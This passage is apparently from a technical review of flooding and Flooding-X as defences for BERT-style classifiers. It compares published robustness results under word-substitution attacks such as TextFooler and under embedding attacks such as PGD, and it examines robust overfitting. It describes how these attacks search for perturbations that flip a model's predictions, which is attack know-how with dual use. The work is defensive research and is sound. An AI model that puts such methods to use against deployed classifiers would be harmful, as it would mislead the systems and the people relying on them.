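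The middle term is zero when both steps use the same batch. When the batches differ, it is usually larger than the gradient penalty, because it is proportional to ε instead of ε². Suppose that batch A has the loss θ²/2, batch B has the loss (θ − 0.5)²/2, the flood level is 0.3 and ε is 0.1. Starting from θ = 1, descent on A gives θ = 0.9. The loss on B is then 0.08, which is below the flood level, so the next step ascends and θ becomes 0.94. The mismatch between the batches accounts for 0.05 of the total movement of 0.06, and the gradient penalty accounts for the other 0.01.

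Flooding ascends on the batches that the model already fits well and descends on the ones it fits badly. The mismatches would tend to average out if the batches for ascent were chosen at random, but the choice depends on their loss. With mini-batches, the main effect of flooding may therefore be to even out the losses, with the gradient penalty as a minor addition.

The derivation uses plain gradient descent, but researchers usually fine-tune BERT with Adam, which moves the weights along a running average of roughly the last ten gradients. One reversed gradient changes that average, but the step may still lower the loss.

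Mini-batches also change the objective. Suppose two batches have losses of 0.05 and 0.15 and *b* is 0.1. Their average loss is 0.1, so flooding applied to the whole dataset would not change the weights. Applied batch by batch, flooding gives each batch a flooded loss of 0.15 and pushes the first batch's loss up and the second's down. Ishida and colleagues show that the average of the flooded batch losses is never lower than the flooded loss on the full data, so mini-batch training minimises an upper bound on the full-data loss after flooding.

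Averaging hides differences within a batch too. Two texts with losses of 0.01 and 0.19 average 0.1, and flooding treats the batch as finished although the model is overconfident on one text and unsure of the other. Xie and colleagues (2022), in *iFlood*, trace flooding's instability to a discrepancy between its objective and its implementation. Their method applies the flood level to each example before averaging:

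$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|\ell_i - b| + b\big)$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example *i*. Holland and Nakatani's version, SoftAD, also works example by example but replaces the abrupt switch of sign with a gradual one. It multiplies each example's gradient by *x*/√(*x*² + 1), where *x* is the example's loss minus *b*. With *b* = 0.1, an example with a loss of 0.25 gets a weight of 0.15 and one with a loss of 0.04 gets −0.06, so examples near the flood level barely move the model. SoftAD had a smaller gap between test and training loss than flooding on all seven datasets. Work on variants continues: *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) adapts flooding to datasets in which some classes have far more images than others.

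### From a flat loss to a robust model

Liu and colleagues argue that flooding leads the model into a smooth region of the loss and that smoothness makes it robust. They write in their conclusion that they "theoretically prove" this, but their derivation covers only the first of the four steps the argument needs.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Alternating descent and ascent reduces the squared gradient norm | Proved for full-batch gradient descent, to a close approximation |
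| Reducing the gradient norm leads to weights around which the loss is flat | Conjectured, with some support from image models |
| A loss that is flat around the weights is also flat around the input | Proved only for small changes and under extra conditions |
| A loss that is flat around the input resists word substitution | Conjectured |

The second step is doubtful because a model can get a small gradient just by fitting its training data almost perfectly. Its predicted probabilities then nearly equal the labels, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Karakida and colleagues found that plain training always ended with a gradient norm close to zero, whatever the learning rate. Ishida and colleagues likewise found that gradients of the training loss were often larger with flooding than without it. If flooding helps, it must do so by finding flatter points among those with the same loss. The θ²/2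 example has no such points because the loss alone fixes the slope, and θ just hovers around the flood level. A network with millions of weights, however, has many points with equal loss and different slopes. Ishida and colleagues only expected flooding to drift towards the flatter ones, and supported the idea with plots of the loss surface.

The intuition for the third step is that a linear classifier multiplies weights by inputs, so for any change to the input, some change to the weights has the same effect. In the PGD example, the logistic classifier had weights (2, −1) and input (1, 0.5). PGD moved the input by 0.5 and cut the margin from 1.5 to 0.38. Changing the weights to (1.10, −1.45) instead gives the same margin. If the loss were flat across that change in the weights, the attack would fail. But the change has length 1.0, nearly half the weights' original length of 2.24, so the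 loss would have to be flat over a wide region.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to deep networks in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*. They conclude that flatness protects against small changes to an input but not larger ones. Attacks on their image models often pushed an input out of a sharp region into a large, flat one where the model was confidently wrong.

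Their formula for sharpness in the last layer makes things awkward for flooding. For one example, sharpness is

$$\|w\|^2\,\|\phi\|^2\,\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)$$

where *w* is the last layer's weights, φ is the features it receives and *ŷ*ⱼ is the predicted probability of class *j*. The sum shrinks as confidence grows. With two classes, it is 0.002 at 99.9% confidence and 0.17 at the 90.5% that a flood level of 0.1 implies. By this measure, holding confidence down makes the model about 86 times sharper, unless the weights or features shrink enough to compensate.

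The proof also has a gap. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that Walter and colleagues assume a minimum of the average loss in their robustness guarantee, but then treat every example's gradient as zero. Opazo's counterexample has three identical inputs, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best possible model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, and the three gradients cancel although none is zero. Moving an input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss by over 210 times what the published formula allows. The missing gradient term is especially important for flooding, which deliberately stops training while individual gradients are still substantial.

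Opazo supplies a corrected bound. If *d* is a change to the features, the loss on an example rises by at most

$$\|d\|\,\|g_\phi\| + \frac{D^2}{8}\,\|d\|^2$$

where *g*_φ is the gradient with respect to the features and *D* is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For a small change, the first term dominates. It contains the slope with respect to the features, whereas flooding penalises the slope with respect to the weights. The bound extends to the model's input only if one also knows how much the rest of the network can magnify a change.

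The experimental support is also indirect. Liu and colleagues cite Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021). *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* found a correlation between flatness and robustness in image models that had already gone through adversarial training. Liu and colleagues also added random noise to BERT's embeddings on SST-2 and found that the loss changed most smoothly for the Flooding-X model, but a random noise test is much easier to pass than an attack.

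### Flooding-X and the choice of the flood level

Liu and colleagues found that robustness depends strongly on the flood level *b*. On SST-2, a slight change in *b* made a large difference to accuracy under TextFooler. If *b* is too low, training is almost the same as plain fine-tuning, and if it is too high, the model never converges. The best value also differs between datasets, so plain flooding needs a long search in small steps. Flooding-X uses the same loss but narrows the search by estimating when the model is about to overfit and setting *b* to the training loss at that point.

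The estimate relies on gradient accordance, which measures whether learning from some examples helps with others. A small descent step of size ε on example 1 changes the loss on example 2 by about −ε*g*₁·*g*₂, so that loss falls if the two examples' gradients, *g*₁ and *g*₂, point in similar directions and rises if they point in opposing ones.

Comparing every pair of examples would take too long, so Liu and colleagues split each batch by class and compute one gradient per class. Let *g*ₛⁱ be the gradient for the examples of class *i* in batch *s*. With *k* classes, the accordance of batches *s* and *t* is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different classes:

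$$S(B_s,B_t) = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\cos\big(g_s^i,\,g_t^j\big)$$

For a stretch of training with *N* batches, the gradient accordance is

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{s<t} S(B_s,B_t)$$

If the positive reviews in one batch and the negative reviews in another have a cosine similarity of 0.3, and the opposite pairing has −0.1, the accordance of the two batches is the mean, 0.1. The last formula would give 0.05 because it divides by twice the number of pairs, but the method uses only the sign, which is the same either way.

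To choose *b*, one fine-tunes the model without flooding and computes the accordance every few batches. Overfitting begins during the period when the accordance changes sign, and the training losses in that period are the candidates for *b*. A second training run then uses flooding with one of those values.

The paper is inconsistent about which way the sign changes. By its definition of the criterion, a positive value means that the batches help one another and a negative value means that the model has overfitted to some of them. In the analysis of the results, however, the accordance changes from negative to positive just before the test loss rises. The caption of the accompanying plot describes the model as overfitted when the accordance is above zero, but then describes a change from positive to negative.

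One would expect the accordance to change from negative to positive, at least in the output layer of a two-class model. Texts from different classes move that layer's weights in opposite directions if their features are similar, as they tend to be early in fine-tuning. Once the model has learned to give the two classes opposite features, both texts move the weights in the same direction. The accordance can therefore turn positive because the model has learned to separate the classes, whether or not it has begun to overfit. Someone who reimplements the method can still look for a change of sign in either direction, but has no clear rule for choosing among several. On QNLI, the accordance changed so little that Liu and colleagues had trouble locating the onset of overfitting.

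The Flooding-X paper credits its criterion with finding better flood levels than a search does. Its plain flooding baseline used the best level from a search in steps of 0.01, yet Flooding-X was more robust to TextFooler on all five datasets. Since the two methods differ only in the flood level *b*, the advantage must come from a level that the search missed or from variation between training runs.

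## How the methods compare under word-substitution attacks

In the 2022 paper that introduced it, Flooding-X had higher accuracy under attack than PGD and FreeLB in most tests. Researchers have since rerun the same baselines on other models and datasets, and the ranking has often changed.

### The 2022 comparison

Liu and colleagues trained BERT-base on five datasets and attacked each model with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger. They trained for ten epochs with every method and used five search steps per batch for the adversarial methods. The table shows percent accuracy under TextFooler.

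| Method | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 | QNLI | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 24.5 | 20.5 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| PGD | 26.3 | 37.2 | 16.6 | 28.1 | 6.9 |
| FreeLB | 29.5 | 32.3 | 15.4 | 23.3 | 8.2 |
| TAVAT | 27.6 | 39.7 | 19.6 | – | – |
| InfoBERT | 27.4 | 29.2 | 18.6 | 23.1 | 9.1 |
| Flooding | 39.5 | 38.8 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 15.9 |
| Flooding-X | 40.5 | 42.4 | 34.9 | 27.9 | 19.9 |

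Flooding-X has the largest lead on SST-2, where its accuracy is about twice that of PGD and three times that of plain fine-tuning. Ordinary flooding also beats every adversarial method on IMDB, SST-2 and MRPC.

PGD beats Flooding-X in a few cases. On QNLI, the two are level under TextFooler, but PGD is ahead under TextBugger, 33.8% to 29.5%. On AG News under BERT-Attack, accuracy is 32.8% for PGD, 27.4% for Flooding-X and only 12.7% for FreeLB, although FreeLB is just five points behind PGD under TextFooler. The ranking of the same models therefore depends on the attack.

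Flooding takes much less time per epoch than the adversarial methods. In tests by Liu and colleagues, one epoch on SST-2 took 260 seconds with plain fine-tuning, 272 with flooding, 967 with TAVAT, 1,041 with FreeLB, 1,305 with PGD and 2,174 with InfoBERT, all on the same type of graphics card. On IMDB, an epoch took 18 minutes with plain fine-tuning and more than five hours with InfoBERT. InfoBERT's slowness is surprising because its developers reported shorter training times than FreeLB's. Liu and colleagues may have run the slower version that adds InfoBERT to FreeLB, since they list five search steps for all the adversarial methods.

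The time per epoch excludes the time spent choosing the flood level. Flooding-X first needs a run of plain fine-tuning to find the level, which roughly doubles its total training time but keeps it well below PGD's. Ordinary flooding needs one run for every level tried, so trying five levels takes as long as training once with PGD.

### The same baselines on newer encoders

Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT and Flooding-X on four pretrained models: BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa (a newer encoder of similar design) and BGE-M3 (an embedding model with 567 million parameters). They trained for four epochs and attacked every text in the test sets instead of a sample. The table gives accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler, in percent.

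| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | BGE-M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| PGD | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| FreeLB | 8.6 | 6.4 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| TAVAT | 10.7 | 9.2 | 11.0 | 6.7 |
| Flooding-X | 11.6 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 4.5 |

None of these models is robust in any useful sense. Even the best of them misclassifies 88% of the reviews under attack.

The benchmark also includes MRPC, a second set of film-review sentences called MR, and SciTail, in which the model decides whether one science sentence follows from another. With BERT, all four methods beat plain fine-tuning on all four datasets under TextFooler. Across the twelve combinations of the other three models and the four datasets, TAVAT beat plain fine-tuning in eleven, FreeLB in six, PGD in five and Flooding-X in four. TAVAT's average gain over those twelve was only about 2 points. Most published evidence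 for these defences comes from BERT, and these results suggest that much of the benefit does not carry over to other encoders.

In Wang and Lin's SST-2 results with BERT, Flooding-X scored higher than PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, although they write that it consistently underperforms the other baselines. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards labels such as 0.9 instead of 1, scored slightly higher than Flooding-X at 12.3%, and a version designed for adversarial robustness reached 15.5%. The highest score, 43.3%, came from a form of temperature scaling, which changes the model's confidence and can also mislead the attack.

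RoBERTa was also tested on two multiple-choice datasets, SIQA (everyday social situations) and CSQA (common sense). On SIQA, accuracy under TextFooler was 58.0% with plain fine-tuning, 58.4% with PGD, 59.0% with FreeLB and 62.3% with TAVAT. On CSQA, the standard baselines were within 1.4 points of one another.

### Removing a dominant direction

*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, a 2025 paper that shares two authors with the benchmark, reran the baselines to test a new defence called PuRe. Let *X* be the matrix of token vectors that a text produces in the model's last layer. PuRe finds the direction *v* that accounts for the largest share of those vectors' total squared length and removes it:

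$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv)v^{\top}$$

It then combines the remaining vectors into one vector for the whole text and passes that to the classifier. Training is otherwise plain fine-tuning. The idea is that frequent words tend to align with the dominant direction, and an attacker can exploit a direction that affects every text.

With BERT-base on SST-2, PuRe kept 30.4% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 6.3% for plain fine-tuning and 12.6% for PGD. PuRe had the highest accuracy under TextFooler on all six classification datasets except MRPC, where Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble reached 22.0% and PuRe 17.2%.

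Randomness seems to account for part of PuRe's gain. PuRe estimates *v* with random projections to save time, and when *v* was calculated exactly, accuracy under TextFooler fell to 24.5% on SST-2 and to 3.9% on MRPC. The exact version also had lower clean accuracy on MRPC, so it may have trained badly there. But TextFooler ranks words by small changes in confidence, and random variation in the output can disrupt that ranking without making the model more stable. A fair test would let the attacker average several queries for each text.

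PuRe also helped less on Qwen2.5, a newer generative model. Removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1%, and removing three raised it to 13.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 91.2%.

### Four results for one baseline

SST-2 is the best dataset for comparing studies because several trained BERT-base on it and attacked the model with TextFooler. Islam and colleagues did so in 2024 to test GenFighter. The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent.

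| Method | Liu and colleagues | Islam and colleagues | Wang and Lin | *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 10.8 | 26.3 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| PGD | 16.6 | – | 8.7 | 12.6 |
| FreeLB | 15.4 | – | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| TAVAT | 19.6 | – | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Flooding-X | 34.9 | 32.0 | 11.6 | 4.1 |

Flooding-X has the highest score in two of the three studies that tested all five methods, and the lowest in the third, below plain fine-tuning. The two 2025 papers report these opposite results, although they used the same model, attack library, number of epochs and candidate learning rates.

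In Islam and colleagues' results, the ranking also reversed between datasets. FreeLB++ beat Flooding-X on SST-2, 37.5% to 32.0%, but lost to it on IMDB, 22.1% to 31.9%. With RoBERTa on AG News, Flooding-X gave no benefit under TextFooler, scoring 49.5% compared with 49.6% for plain fine-tuning.

The ranking of InfoBERT and PGD also differs between papers. Liu and colleagues found InfoBERT about 2 points ahead of PGD on both SST-2 and MRPC, while *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* reports PGD ahead by more than 4 points on both.

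In all three studies that tested them, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT improved BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on every classification dataset, by between half a point and 25 points. TAVAT also beat FreeLB on SST-2 each time. On IMDB, FreeLB was slightly ahead of TAVAT in Liu and colleagues' tests and in the 2021 benchmark by Li, Xu and colleagues.

### Agreement that is not replication

Some of the apparent agreement between papers comes from reused numbers. The two 2025 papers report identical MRPC scores, to two decimal places, for plain fine-tuning, PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT. The scores must come from the same runs, so FreeLB's lead over PGD on MRPC in both papers counts as one result.

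*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) gives scores for eleven earlier defences of BERT on IMDB under TextFooler. Plain BERT scores 10.3%, PGD 26.0%, FreeLB 29.0%, InfoBERT 19.0% and FreeLB++ 45.3%. The plain BERT and FreeLB++ scores match those in the 2021 benchmark exactly, and the FreeLB and InfoBERT scores differ by less than half a point. The new table seems to reuse the older scores with some rounding.

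The new method in the table penalises a bound on how strongly each input number can affect each output. Bouri and Saoud report 90.6% for it, tested on 500 reviews with TextFooler's default settings. The 2021 benchmark limited the share of words the attacker could change, so if the baseline scores come from that benchmark, the 45-point lead over FreeLB++ comes from comparing models that faced different attacks.

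### FreeLB on a larger model

In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) used FreeLB as their adversarial-training baseline for Llama 3 8B, an open generative model. They trained the model with three search steps and LoRA, which adds a small number of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They tested it against TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS and random typing errors. FEVER tests fact-checking, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining several facts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

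| Dataset | No defence, clean | FreeLB, clean | No defence, attacked | FreeLB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8 | 76.3 | 24.5 | 67.3 |
| SIQA | 52.6 | 82.1 | 40.6 | 65.0 |
| HotpotQA | 44.0 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 43.8 |
| CSQA | 68.1 | 74.1 | 48.0 | 22.1 |

FreeLB helps a lot on FEVER and SIQA but hurts on HotpotQA and CSQA. Abouzaid and colleagues suggest that robustness to shifted embeddings does not reliably transfer to attacks that change words.

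Much of the gain on FEVER and SIQA probably comes from ordinary training. FreeLB usually adds a few points at most to clean accuracy, but here the gains are 25 and 30 points. The paper describes all its models as fine-tuned, yet the undefended Llama scores lower on SIQA than the far smaller RoBERTa did after plain fine-tuning in Wang and Lin's benchmark (71.2%). If the undefended Llama had little or no training on the task, the measured gains include the effect of fine-tuning itself. Comparing the FreeLB model with a Llama 3 trained in the same way but without perturbations would show how much the perturbations add.

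Some of the scores are also inconsistent. Without a defence, accuracy on HotpotQA is higher under attack than on clean text, which can't happen if the attacker only edits questions the model got right. The paper defines attack success rate as the share of attacked inputs with a wrong answer, so for a model that never refuses, this rate and the accuracy under attack should add up to 100%. For the undefended model on CSQA, they add up to 111%. Calculating accuracy from the success rates changes the figures but still leaves FreeLB ahead on FEVER and SIQA and behind on HotpotQA and CSQA.

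The paper's own defence uses a small network to choose between PuRe and two models that can refuse to answer. Under attack on SIQA, it refuses 96.8% of questions and answers 94.1% of the rest correctly. That accuracy is not comparable with FreeLB's, because FreeLB has to answer every question. Over all attacked questions, the defence answers about 3% correctly, and FreeLB answers 65% correctly. The refusals are still useful, since the system refuses only 0.3% of unaltered SIQA questions and so recognises these attacks well.

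### Why the order changes

Under attack, plain BERT's accuracy on SST-2 was 26.3% in Islam and colleagues' tests and 10.8% in Liu and colleagues'. The first group used the OpenAttack library and the second used TextAttack. TextFooler made an average of 61 queries per text in the first group's tests and 112 in the second's, so the two searches were evidently not equally thorough.

The discrepancy is larger on SIQA. Plain RoBERTa kept 58.0% accuracy under TextFooler in Wang and Lin's benchmark, while plain BERT kept 3.7% in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*. Both papers report following the same earlier protocol. RoBERTa is the stronger model, but a 54-point difference is hard to attribute to that alone. The attack on RoBERTa also made only 16 queries per question, compared with 42 for BERT. An attack that keeps failing normally makes more queries, because it has to work through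 all its candidates, so the attack on RoBERTa probably had fewer words it could change.

Liu and colleagues trained on 67,000 SST-2 examples for ten epochs, while Wang and Lin used the version with 6,920 examples and trained for four. Each model therefore processed about 670,000 examples in the first study and 28,000 in the second. This matters especially for flooding, which acts only once the loss is low. At the fifth epoch, Liu and colleagues' Flooding-X model was only about as robust as plain fine-tuning was at the tenth. Wang and Lin's flooding score of 11.6% after four epochs is close to that level, so they may have stopped before most of the gain appeared.

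Longer training can also favour PGD. On IMDB, PGD trained for thirty epochs in Yang, Liu and He's experiments was far more robust than Flooding-X trained for ten epochs in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has published IMDB results for Flooding-X after thirty epochs.

These comparisons did not tune every method equally. Liu and colleagues searched for the best flood level on each dataset and reported the best result for ordinary flooding, but gave every adversarial method the same five steps. Wang and Lin tried five strengths of label smoothing but left PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT at a library's default settings. Those defaults allow a perturbation of length up to 1, but the search takes only five steps of 0.03, so it moves at most 0.15 from its random start. Li, Xu and colleagues had already shown that PGD makes models much more robust when the search can go further.

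Wang and Lin also chose each learning rate by clean validation accuracy, so the rates they used may not be the best for robustness. Since Flooding-X is so sensitive to the flood level, a difference in flood level between the two 2025 papers could explain why it scored 11.6% in one and 4.1% in the other, though neither paper tests this.

**Chance.** If a model keeps a fraction *A* of *n* attacked texts, the standard error from sampling the texts is

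$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

Liu and colleagues attacked 800 IMDB reviews, so Flooding-X's score of 40.5% has a standard error of 1.7 points. Its one-point lead over ordinary flooding and PGD's 1.8-point lead over plain fine-tuning are both within sampling error. The two 2025 papers tested on all 1,821 SST-2 reviews, which reduces the standard error to between 0.5 and 0.8 points for scores from 4% to 13%. The 7.5-point gap between their Flooding-X scores is too large to be sampling error, so it must come from how the models were trained.

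A larger test set doesn't reduce variation between training runs. The main tables in all four SST-2 studies give one number per method with no error bars, so readers can't tell how much a new random seed would change it. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, which is modest given the 4.4-point spread that Raman and colleagues found for BERT on BoolQ. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and two equally good methods would differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in twenty. Every gap between defences in the SST-2 table that reverses from one study to another is smaller than 9 points, except for Flooding-X's lead in Liu and colleagues' results.

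## Whether flooding alone makes a model robust

A year after Flooding-X appeared, Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT-base on SST-2 with flooding but no adversarial training, then attacked the resulting models with TextFooler. The table gives their results in percent.

| | No flooding | Flood level 0.0125 | Flood level 0.025 | Flood level 0.05 |
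|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under TextFooler | 7.00 | 4.93 | 7.49 | 4.13 |
| Clean accuracy | 91.97 | 91.82 | 91.76 | 91.97 |

They concluded that flooding alone does not improve robustness, which contradicts the threefold gain Liu and colleagues reported on the same task. With 872 test sentences, each score under attack has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 points, and each comes from a single training run. The half-point gain at 0.025 is therefore noise, and the drops of two to three points could come from the random seed, but a gain of over 20 points would still have been obvious.

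### Comparing the two set-ups

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and Rao |
|---|---|---|
| Flood level | Best of a search in steps of 0.01 (flooding), or set by gradient accordance (Flooding-X) | 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.05 |
| Training data | 67,000 examples | 67,349 examples, minus 10% for validation |
| Epochs | 10, with the last model tested | Not stated for these runs |
| Attacked texts | About 1,800 test sentences | 872 sentences from the official validation set |
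| Attack software | TextAttack | TextAttack |
| Training software | MindSpore | Hugging Face Transformers |
| Plain BERT under TextFooler | 10.8% | 7.0% |

The attack and the test sentences probably explain little of the difference between the two groups' results, because both groups used the same implementation of TextFooler and their plain fine-tuned models scored within four points of each other.

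The flood level is a more likely cause. Liu and colleagues had warned that small changes in it greatly affect robustness. Zhu and Rao write that their levels follow the original paper, but they tried three fixed values and did not use gradient accordance to choose between them. These values are also low. A loss of 0.05 corresponds to 95% confidence in the correct class, and a loss of 0.0125 to 99%, so the model can become very confident before flooding has any effect. Zhu and Rao tried levels up to 0.5 when they combined flooding with adversarial training, but they don't report trying this with flooding alone.

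Short training could also contribute to the problem. Most of the gain in Liu and colleagues' experiment came after the seventh epoch, and the training loss takes longer to reach a lower flood level. If Zhu and Rao trained for only three or four epochs, flooding may have had little effect.

Their table also has inconsistencies. Its caption names FreeLB as the adversarial training method, although the table is about training without one. Clean accuracies of 91.82% and 91.76% are impossible with 872 sentences, since 801 correct answers would give 91.86% and 800 would give 91.74%. Both figures fit the 1,821 sentences of the SST-2 test set, so the table may mix two sets of texts. Such a mix would not hide a large gain, but the exact differences deserve little weight.

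None of this fully explains the conflict. Nobody has published an experiment that keeps Zhu and Rao's set-up and varies only the flood level or the number of epochs until the original gain appears.

### Later evidence

The two 2025 benchmarks mostly support Zhu and Rao, though their results are less negative than their conclusions. Wang and Lin call flooding ineffective and argue that it treats all examples uniformly, while a defence needs to target adversarial ones. But with BERT, flooding scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher than plain fine-tuning on every classification dataset, under both TextBugger and TextFooler. The benefit mostly disappeared with other pretrained models.

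In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Flooding-X scored 0.8 to 2.2 points lower than plain fine-tuning under TextFooler on the four single-sentence datasets. It scored higher on the two sentence-pair datasets, with 5.0% against 2.3% on MRPC and 24.8% against 20.8% on SICK, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The paper suggests differences in set-up, data or attacks might explain the conflict with the original result. Both benchmarks trained models for four epochs, so neither tests whether flooding works in longer training.

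The best independent evidence for flooding is still Islam and colleagues' result on IMDB, where Flooding-X more than tripled BERT's accuracy under attack.

*Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness* (Zheng, Xi and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger gains from applying flooding to only half of the training data. Five of the researchers had also worked on Flooding-X.

1. Fine-tune a model normally. During training, attack every training text's embeddings with PGD and record the loss in each epoch.
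2. Average each text's losses over the epochs and select the half with the lowest averages. These "robust instances" tend to be simple texts with an obvious label.
3. Train a new model on all the data, applying flooding separately to each selected text and the ordinary loss to the rest.

Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.1% to 46.8% on SST-2, from 20.8% to 39.4% on QQP (pairs of questions that may be paraphrases) and from 14.7% to 76.6% on AG News. Clean accuracy stayed within a percentage point of plain fine-tuning.

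Zheng and colleagues argue that a model fits the easy texts too quickly. Training on only the most robust half of the texts gave 23.9% accuracy under attack on SST-2, compared with 4.7% for the least robust half. When they alternated between the halves every two epochs, the model gained less and less robustness from the easy texts as their loss approached zero. Flooding keeps that loss from reaching zero, so the easy texts continue to affect the weights.

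The flood level in these plotted experiments was 0.2, four times the highest level that Zhu and Rao tried without an adversary. This supports the idea that Zhu and Rao's levels were too low. But Zheng and colleagues also used PGD to choose the texts. Their main comparison has no model with the same flood level on every text, so it can't separate the effect of the level from that of the selection. Label smoothing on the same half worked about as well as flooding, with 47.3% on SST-2. Both methods affect the model's confidence, which can disrupt TextFooler's search without making the model's decisions more stable.

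### Robust overfitting

Zhu and Rao mainly wanted to study robust overfitting, in which loss on attacked training data falls while loss on attacked test data rises. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described it in image classifiers in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, the error rate under PGD fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Keeping the best model from partway through training let ordinary PGD training match TRADES, a newer method with a reported error rate of 43.4%.

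To look for the same problem in text, Zhu and Rao trained BERT on SST-2 for 100 epochs with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, using ten search steps for each. They then attacked the embeddings of training and test texts with ten-step PGD. The training loss under attack fell to almost zero within a few epochs, while the test loss rose from the early epochs. With images, the test loss had risen only after a cut in the learning rate. Shorter runs on AG News and with DeBERTa showed similar patterns.

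A rising loss can exaggerate the harm, because loss also grows when a model becomes more confident in the same mistakes. Suppose a model misclassifies 20% of attacked texts. If the probability it assigns to the correct class on those texts falls from 0.1 to 0.001, their contribution to the average loss rises from 0.46 to 1.38, although accuracy has not changed. Rice and colleagues' results are clearer evidence of harm because they show the error rate itself rising.

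Zhu and Rao suspected that the models were memorising the adversarial training data. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* had already shown that deep networks have enough capacity to do so. To test this, Zhu and Rao attacked the training texts again. They expected accuracy to fall, because PGD starts from a random point and the new perturbations therefore differed from those the models had seen. But the models trained with FreeLB and TAVAT still classified almost all the training texts correctly. InfoBERT's loss rose gradually but stayed below 0.8.

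This suggests that the models had learned to give the right answer throughout a small region around each training text, not just at the points they had trained on. When Zhu and Rao ran PGD for up to 30 steps, the loss rose and accuracy fell after about ten steps, the number used in training. Each extra step let the perturbation grow, so the models were stable only out to roughly the distance they had trained for.

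Standard remedies for overfitting did little. Dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the test loss under PGD, but it still rose with each epoch, and higher rates reduced accuracy. At rates of 0.7 to 0.9, the loss fell during training, but only because the model was so poor that its loss started high, and it remained inaccurate. Zhu and Rao also varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.01 to 100. Small values hardly changed accuracy, and large ones reduced it. Values of 5 and 10 lowered the loss in later epochs, but it still rose.

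### Adding flooding to adversarial training

With a flood level of 0.1, the test loss under PGD stayed low instead of rising for all three adversarial training methods over 100 epochs, and accuracy under PGD improved. With FreeLB, the test loss was lowest at a flood level of 0.2. Higher levels raised the overall loss, but it still did not grow during training. Training accuracy also fell as the flood level rose, which fits the idea that flooding keeps the model from memorising every example.

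Part of the improvement in loss is almost automatic, since flooding limits the model's confidence and confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The gain in accuracy under PGD is better evidence of a real benefit, but accuracy did not reliably improve under word substitution attacks. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, in percent, with a flood level of 0.1.

| Training | SST-2, BERT | SST-2, with flooding | AG News, DeBERTa | AG News, with flooding |
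|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.00 | – | 12.60 | – |
| FreeLB | 8.94 | 11.93 | 26.00 | 26.60 |
| TAVAT | 14.56 | 11.24 | 25.60 | 21.10 |
| InfoBERT | 6.31 | 6.77 | 27.50 | 29.50 |

Flooding helps FreeLB and InfoBERT slightly and hurts TAVAT on both datasets. The average change over the six comparisons is -0.3 points. FreeLB's three-point gain on SST-2 is about twice its sampling standard error and comes from one run per model. The paper's abstract says that flooding further improves the robustness of all three methods, which is true under PGD attacks but not under TextFooler.

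On SST-2, clean accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points with flooding. The AG News figures are less reliable. TAVAT with flooding has a clean accuracy of 93.58% in both the SST-2 and AG News tables, although the models and datasets differ and every other AG News score is a multiple of 0.1. Someone probably copied the figure from the SST-2 table.

Zhu and Rao don't explain why TAVAT does worse with flooding. Flooding may interfere with the search for perturbations. When the loss is below the flood level, flooding reverses its gradient with respect to the embeddings as well as the weights. If the code uses that gradient to update the perturbation, the update would make inputs easier for the model instead of harder. FreeLB discards its perturbation after each batch, but TAVAT stores one for every token and would carry the error into later batches. Zhu and Rao don't specify which loss guides the search,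 so this is only a guess.

### Why PGD and word substitution disagree

In the experiments with low dropout, FreeLB kept between 76% and 84% accuracy on SST-2 under PGD. Under TextFooler, the FreeLB model kept 8.9%.

The two attacks search very different regions. Zhu and Rao used a step size of 0.01 in training, so ten steps move the whole text by at most 0.1 from its random start. Spread evenly over 17 words, the average sentence length in SST-2, that is about 0.024 per word, far less than the usual distance to another word's embedding. TextFooler replaces a few words and leaves the rest unchanged. A model can be stable throughout the small region and still fail at the nearest synonym, especially if its stability fades soon after the trained distance, as it did here even on texts the model had memorised.

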